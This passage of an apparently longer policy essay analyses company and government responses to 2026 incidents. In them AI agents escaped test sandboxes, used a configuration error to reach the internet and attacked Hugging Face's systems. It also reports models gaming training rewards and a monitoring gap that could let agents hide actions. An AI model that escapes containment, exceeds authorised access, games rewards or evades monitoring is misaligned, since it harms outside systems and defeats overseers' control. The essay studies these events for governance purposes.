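The experiment gives some support to LawZero's ban on rewarding a system for the consequences of its answers, but it also supports a less drastic remedy. If flawed training tasks cause much of the trouble, a developer can fix the tasks and keep the agents. Anthropic also says cheating in training is not the only cause of such incidents.

### How the companies responded

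Companies and governments could respond with a pause, a guardrail, a fallback model, a rule or a change of design. The companies began with pauses. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their training. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. That pause ended on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

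Both companies used the time to build better barriers. Anthropic added a system that detects when an agent tries to escape from a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. OpenAI restricted network access and set teams of its own agents to find ways out. They found several, which OpenAI then closed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes moving the company's training into an "offline world".

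OpenAI also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, or chains of thought. It had mostly used this monitoring on agents that wrote code for its staff, and had not used it on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That is fairly good evidence for the crisis argument's premise that people can adopt only what someone has already prepared. OpenAI could extend this monitoring within weeks because the method existed and its agents already reasoned in words. It also says many of its other improvements were in development well before the incident. The offline environment is a partial exception because OpenAI did much of the work after July. But companies have long known how to disconnect computers from a network, whereas nobody has yet trained a non-agentic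 system at frontier scale.

The new barriers may also have weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

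#### Falling back to a less capable model

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released the less capable GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

The company could make this change quickly because it had a second model available. The change also caused customers relatively little trouble, because they had never had GPT-6.1 Astra and so did not rely on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already used to order medicines would be much harder.

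Sol is still an agent, so OpenAI chose a weaker version of the same design. A weaker model may be safer, but the attack on Hugging Face is a reason for caution. The research model behind most of the attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that also took part.

Anthropic had used a smaller fallback before the summer. In February, it noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, so it returned to an earlier version and changed the tasks. It lost only three days of training because it caught the problem early, which again depended on monitoring it had already built.

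### How governments responded

Governments mostly responded with talks and voluntary commitments. In late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

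Technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. But both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. METR has urged companies to log incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations.

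On 29 September, the Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies had signed the voluntary White House accord. A company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

The US-China dialogue was due to hold its first session in November. Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen that month, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that the two sides still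 had to settle the details of the incident channel.

At the same summit, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed any global regulation that might restrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

The table lists the main responses and classifies each one. "Guardrail" is used broadly here, to include barriers that keep agents off the internet.

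| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Anthropic pauses cyber tests and riskier training, then resumes most of this work with automatic blocking | Pause, then guardrail | Anthropic |
| 18 August | *Time* reports that OpenAI has paused frontier training | Pause | Heath |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes plans for stronger isolation, wider monitoring and better training of agents | Mostly guardrail | OpenAI |
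| By 31 August | Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its staff sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which calls for greater coordination on the pace of development | Call for a rule | Anthropic |
| 16 September | Canada and Germany announce funding for LawZero | Research towards a change of design | LawZero |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days, then resumes without internet access | Pause, then guardrail | The Tribune |
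| Late September | The United States and China agree on an incident channel and a dialogue | Rule about communication | CBS News |
| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol instead | Fallback model | Reuters |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary rule | Associated Press |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Rule about use | AsiaOne |

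### Did anyone choose a different kind of AI?

There is no public sign that any leading developer replaced its agents with a non-agentic system, or that any government required this. OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and in all four areas the company assumes it will keep building agents. Its changes to training come closest to a change of design, but they are meant to produce better-behaved agents, as are Anthropic's measures.

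The agreement on military decisions limits what AI systems may do without people, somewhat like proposals for tool AI. But it restricts how armed forces use AI, so they could keep the same systems. For example, a general could comply by approving an agent's recommendations.

Canada and Germany put public money into a different design, but it is less clear whether they did so because of the incidents. LawZero made that connection, but none of the ministers quoted in its announcement mentioned the incidents. The German minister's remark about uncontrollable agents came closest, but he could have said the same a year earlier.

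It is also unclear from the timing whether the incidents prompted the commitment. The announcement came about eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Governments rarely arrange such a large commitment that quickly, and Bengio had hoped for public funding since 2025. The incidents may have made an existing proposal easier to approve. If so, the case fits the crisis argument well, because the advocates had a proposal ready when the incidents drew attention. Dated records of the negotiations would show whether the two governments had decided before July.

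### Three explanations for what happened

The simplest explanation is that no alternative was ready. Nobody could have switched to Scientist AI in August 2026, because LawZero hadn't finished building it. Companies turned to what already existed or what engineers could build in weeks, which fits this explanation. But it doesn't explain why no government set a deadline for replacing agents, even though governments set deadlines for replacing CFCs before the main substitutes were on sale. It also doesn't explain why nobody publicly moved towards narrow tools, which are already available for some jobs.

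A second possibility is that the incidents were not severe enough. There were no reports of deaths or hospital closures. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also had a reassuring explanation, because the agents had been running without its normal safeguards. In a test it created after the incident, adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. If that result is reliable, a guardrail was a sensible response and a new design would have been excessive. But OpenAI had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and it described some of these experiments as preliminary.

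OpenAI also called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. So the incidents were alarming enough to stop training and to help put AI incidents on a summit's agenda, but they may still have been far from alarming enough to make a government give up agents.

Commercial and political incentives could also have blocked a switch to a safer design, even if one had been available. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to take part in the scheme the longer they worked. But it describes this persistence as crucial for complex tasks, and customers pay for it. Trump refused to accept global rules. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China will allow. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is based in the two countries whose governments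 funded an alternative, so those governments had less to lose from a switch.

The companies did delay training, however, and OpenAI gave up a product launch. These were mostly temporary sacrifices that left the business of selling agents intact, so they don't show what a company would do if safety required it to stop selling them. Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a coordinated and verifiable way to slow development, which suggests that it sees limits to what one company can do alone.

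#### What would tell them apart

These explanations lead to different predictions about future incidents. If a lack of alternatives was the main obstacle, a tested design that sacrifices little to be safer should attract buyers and regulators after another incident of similar severity. If the incidents were too mild, a much worse one should lead governments to restrict agents or set a deadline for replacing them, whether or not a substitute is ready. If incentives were the obstacle, companies should keep using agents after a serious incident, even for jobs that a narrow tool already does as well.

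The events of 2026 don't show which of the three obstacles was the main one, because a switch that year was unlikely whichever it was. Suppose someone initially thinks the three are equally likely. The chance of no switch might be 99% if no alternative was ready, 95% if the incidents were too mild and 97% if incentives stood in the way. Learning that nobody switched would change the probabilities from a third each to about 34%, 33% and 33%.

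An incident after a safer design is ready would be much better evidence of what had prevented a switch. Suppose the chance of a switch is then 60% if readiness had been the main obstacle, 10% if severity had been, and 5% if incentives had been. A switch would raise the probability that readiness was the main obstacle from 34% to about 81%, while no switch would lower it to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes one main obstacle, though several may each have been enough to prevent a switch.

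Researchers might not have to wait for another incident to learn more. Records of OpenAI's safety committee discussions in August 2026 could show whether anyone proposed a different design, and whether colleagues rejected it because it hadn't been developed, because they thought better monitoring was enough, or because it would have cost too much.

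## How preparing an alternative could delay or weaken restraint

Work on a safer AI design could make governments less likely to restrain the riskier one. Opponents of rules could cite the work as a reason to wait, and companies could face less pressure to slow down. The work could also lead to a hasty switch to a flawed design, improve the riskier systems, or use money and people that would do more good elsewhere.

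### Waiting for a substitute

Suppose a minister proposes to stop hospitals from using AI agents to buy medicines. An industry group could reply that researchers are already working on something safer, so the government should wait until they finish. That wait could last forever. For example, suppose a law bans agents once a safer system can do 90% of what they do. If the safer system reaches 80% and then improves only as fast as agents do, the ban never takes effect.

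Climate researchers have a similar worry, called mitigation deterrence, that plans to remove carbon dioxide from the air might delay cuts in emissions. Markusson (2025), in *Little big*, considers this risk real and doubts that people involved in climate policy take it very seriously. He examines the argument that carbon removal is too small to deter anything. LawZero is also tiny beside the leading AI companies, but it could still help opponents of rules, because they need only the prospect of a substitute and a small research programme can provide that.

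The best reply is that opponents can demand a substitute whether or not anyone is working on one. If nobody is, they can truthfully say that a ban would leave hospitals with nothing to replace their agents. A credible programme lets the minister propose a date for the ban, just as the CFC industry's five-year estimate made it harder to call a phase-out impossible. But this helps her only if the government sets the date, because letting the industry decide when the substitute is good enough would help her opponents.

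### A promise that relieves the pressure

Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that Bengio had felt desperate about AI three years earlier but now believed a technical solution was possible. According to the headline, he claimed to have found a solution to the technology's greatest risks. The article explained only much further down that he thought his method also needed strong governance. Someone who read only the headline might have concluded that governments could leave the problem to scientists.

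Three philosophers make a more radical argument against safety work. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her makes the fall worse. They argue that safety measures may do the same for AI:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point.
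2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues add that AI that seems safe might attract more funding, which would speed up the development of dangerous systems.

This objection applies to a guardrail like the one LawZero plans. The guardrail might prevent small accidents with a hospital's AI agents, and the hospital might then let the agents run the pharmacy, the operating theatres and the payroll. Preventing small accidents would also remove some of the warning shots that the crisis argument depends on.

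But the argument is much weaker if failure is possible rather than certain, because a climber who might reach the top has a good reason to want chalk. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets increasingly hard to achieve. They accept that the argument doesn't apply to some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab if she slips. It also doesn't apply to replacing agents with a non-agentic system, but for a different reason. That is more like persuading the climber to stay on the ground, at least until somebody puts the system in a loop that takes actions.

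They also consider that a mild first failure might teach people too little, while a worse one would make them stop for good. They call this idea somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. The incidents of 2026 slightly support it, because they interrupted training but did not lead any government to limit agents.

A better reply to the worry about complacency is that researchers who want a safer design also have a reason to want a slowdown. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next replaces it. Carlsmith thinks this matters even if AI systems do most of the safety research, because those systems need time too.

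Companies that profit from agents could repeat Bengio's hopes for a technical solution and leave out his calls for restraint. In his October letter, Bengio wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control, and also that "We need to slow down." In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he called it urgent to stop the advance towards systems that people can't reliably control.

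### What experiments on geoengineering found

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It wouldn't remove the greenhouse gases that cause warming, so critics worry about moral hazard. Voters who hear about a technical fix may care less about cutting emissions, just as someone with fire insurance may be less careful with candles.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested whether reading about solar geoengineering makes people less willing to support or take other action on climate change. In their study of 2,284 Americans, one group read about climate change and solar geoengineering, another about climate change and ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to make the study's purpose harder to guess. Participants could then donate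 money they had earned in the study to climate charities, click on links to climate petitions, and say whether they supported a carbon tax and planned to reduce their own emissions. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect, and further tests gave evidence against any effect large enough to matter.

Other results are mixed. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that a very optimistic description of geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, but a more moderate one did not. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also cite an American study in which information about geoengineering increased support for a carbon tax, and a German one in which it made people more willing to pay for emission cuts. People may reason that if scientists are considering something so drastic, the problem must be serious.

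These studies are mildly reassuring about public opinion, but weaker evidence about AI. A safer AI design sounds less frightening than a plan to dim the sun, so it may do less to alarm people into supporting restraint. Its advocates also have to raise money, which gives them a reason to describe it optimistically. Most importantly, decisions about AI depend heavily on a few ministers and executives, some of whom would benefit from delay. In one game about climate disasters that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe, players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, but players acting as policymakers somewhat expected the citizens to show it. A minister who expects voters to relax might drop a proposal for limits even if voters would still have supported it.

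### A flawed design that stays in place

After a serious accident, a government might require companies to adopt the first safer design that looks good enough. Hospitals would connect it to their suppliers, train their staff to use it and write contracts that depend on it. If inspectors found a serious flaw two years later, the hospitals would have to repeat this work, and many would ask for an exemption. A second switch can take a long time, as with HCFCs and HFCs, the chemicals that replaced CFCs and then had to be replaced themselves.

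Widespread use of one design could also make its flaws more dangerous. Suppose ten developers each use a different design, and each design has an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that at least one design is flawed is about 40%, but the chance that all of them are flawed is almost zero, so people could switch to another. If all ten developers use the same design, both chances are 5%. Several designs are therefore better if the main concern is keeping hospitals running, while one shared design is better if a single failure could cause a catastrophe and the shared design is no more likely to be flawed than the others. A design that a government chose in a hurry may well have more than a 5% chance of a flaw.

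The flaw may also be hard to find before the switch. Bengio told CBS News that current training is like rewarding drivers for arriving early while using detectors to catch them speeding. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. He expects LawZero's methods to avoid this problem, but a regulator with three weeks for testing would struggle to tell whether they had.

This objection is a reason to start preparing earlier. If nobody has tested a safer design by the time the accident happens, the government will have to choose among proposals that people know even less about. An imperfect substitute may still be worth adopting, as HCFCs were, if it is much less dangerous and the government can replace it later.

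### Research that improves the riskier systems

Researchers can't always keep a discovery about safety from making AI more capable. *What just happened?*, an essay whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers greatly accelerated AI over the past decade. *What just happened?* gives two examples from OpenAI:

- **Learning from human ratings.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers developed the method partly to make models follow people's wishes. OpenAI then reported that raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters that it had trained this way to those of one with 175 billion that it hadn't.
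- **Looking things up.** Some researchers joined the WebGPT project because they thought a model that could search the web would be more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose success brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano, who worked on the first method, thinks it mattered less. According to the essay, he argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. The figures from the raters are evidence against his view, since they suggest that human feedback made models much more useful. But they don't show how long someone else would have taken to build a similar product, and the essay leaves open whether faster progress was bad for the world.

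The same thing could happen with Scientist AI. Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had shifted towards shorter-term goals and wanted to show a way to train AI without almost systematically teaching it to cheat. Companies that sell agents would like such a method too, because customers don't want agents that cheat. Agents that cheat less would be safer in one respect, but customers might also trust them with more.

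LawZero has some protection against this because it has no agents to sell and its board decides how it shares its work. Researchers inside the leading companies have less control over how their employers use what they discover. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt objects especially to safety work at those companies. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that working at one of them could be the best step for some of its readers.

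The best reply is that companies already spend heavily on making agents more capable, so LawZero's discoveries may add little to what they would learn anyway. This argument is more convincing for research useful only in a non-agentic system than for better training methods in general. Keeping the research secret would reduce the risk that companies use it to build more capable agents, but would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the design is safe.

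### Competition for money and people

Someone who wants restraint could fund it more directly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. The halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that development could safely resume, which might take decades. The paper lists about 400 research questions, including how governments could monitor chips and what they should do in an emergency. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which moved its focus from technical research towards policy and communication.

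This is a strong objection because an off switch would be useful whichever safer design succeeded, and even if none did. Without a rule, a safer design could even put careless companies ahead.

But funding safer designs doesn't always take money away from an off switch. Germany may be willing to pay for a laboratory in Berlin but not for chip inspections. Many machine learning researchers would also be poor at drafting treaties, though some could develop ways to inspect chips or training runs.

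A safer design would still be useful even with an off switch. Barnett and Scher accept that their favoured plan is incomplete and would delay the benefits of AI. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves new steps once they are safe enough. If governments can't enforce a complete halt for long, they may soon have to decide what to approve, and research on safer designs would give them options to consider.

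### When preparation does more harm than good

A simple calculation can combine the possible benefit and harm. Let e be the chance that governments restrain risky AI before any serious incident. If they don't, let w be the chance that an incident opens a policy window, and a the chance that they then adopt restraint. The total chance of restraint is:

e + (1 − e) × w × a

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without preparation e is 0.15, w is 0.4 and a is 0.1. The total is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.184, or 18.4%. Now suppose that preparation raises a to 0.3 but may also lower e.

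| Case | Chance of early restraint (e) | Chance of adoption in a window (a) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0.15 | 0.1 | 18.4% |
| Preparation doesn't affect early restraint | 0.15 | 0.3 | 25.2% |
| Preparation slightly weakens early restraint | 0.10 | 0.3 | 20.8% |
| Preparation greatly weakens early restraint | 0.05 | 0.3 | 16.4% |

With w and a fixed, whether preparation helps depends on how far early restraint (e) falls. Preparation does more harm than good if e falls below about 0.073, roughly half its original value. If the agreement argument is right, e should rise instead, because a safer design means restraint requires giving up less. If e rose to 0.20, the total would be 29.6%.

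The break-even point depends on the other assumptions. If preparation raises a only to 0.2, it does harm if e falls to 0.10, because the total is then 17.2%. Rarer windows have a similar effect. If w is 0.2, the total is 16.7% without preparation and 15.4% with preparation that lowers e to 0.10 and raises a to 0.3.

The calculation also gives restraint after an incident the same value as early restraint, although by then people may have died and riskier systems may have spread. If late restraint is worth half as much, the case without preparation scores 0.15 + 0.034/2 = 0.167. Preparation that lowers e to 0.10 scores 0.10 + 0.108/2 = 0.154, so it is now harmful. With these numbers, preparation that reduces the chance of early restraint by five percentage points is worthwhile only if late restraint is worth at least about two-thirds as much as early restraint.

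The same method can compare ways to spend money. Suppose that work on verification and draft rules raises a only to 0.2 but leaves e at 0.15, while a safer design raises a to 0.3 but lowers e to 0.10. The total is 21.8% for the first and 20.8% for the second. A funder may therefore achieve more by preventing the fall in e than by making the design ready a little sooner.

### How funders and governments could limit the harm

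A government could publish readiness tests, with a pass mark for each, before the results are known. It might use the six tests of coverage, safety cost, evidence, scale, switching time and outside confirmation. For example, it could require a safer system to predict a hospital's demand for medicines within 5% and to be in use within three months. The pass marks should depend on what hospitals need, not on what the latest agents can do. Fixed pass marks would make it harder for advocates to call an unfinished design ready, or for opponents to keep asking for more.

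Funders could pay for independent trials and let someone other than the developer choose the testers. LawZero says its safety argument holds "under clearly stated conditions", so testers could look for cases where those conditions fail. They could work with the training code in confidence and publish what they find without releasing methods that would improve agents.

Disappointing results would be useful too. Ocean iron fertilisation is a proposal to add iron to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says critics feared that field trials would be a slippery slope. Instead, more than a dozen experiments raised doubts about the method's effectiveness and side effects, and policymakers turned to more promising ideas. Trials of a safer AI design could similarly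 expose exaggerated claims about it before governments relied on it.

The most direct way to protect early restraint is to set a deadline that doesn't depend on whether a substitute is ready. *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments could reduce the risk of carbon removal delaying emission cuts by setting separate requirements for each. For AI, a law could require a person's approval for any spending by a hospital agent from January 2029, while a separate budget paid for research on safer designs. The limit would then apply on schedule to everyone it covers, whether the research was slow or promising.

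Calling for both safer designs and rules isn't enough. *Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026) criticises people who call for both carbon removal and emission cuts without explaining how to achieve both, because such calls do little to prevent delay. Setting a date makes the commitment specific, provided that the government enforces it. A sensible start would be jobs that staff could take back if no substitute arrived, such as approving payments.

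Governments should also review the substitute after people adopt it. They could license a design for six years, inspect it every year and withdraw the licence early only if they found a serious danger. A guaranteed period would partly answer DuPont's complaint that the threat of future regulation discourages investment in substitutes. Developers would have to report failures and keep enough records for inspectors to investigate them. Funders could keep a second design in development so that hospitals could switch to it if the first lost its licence.
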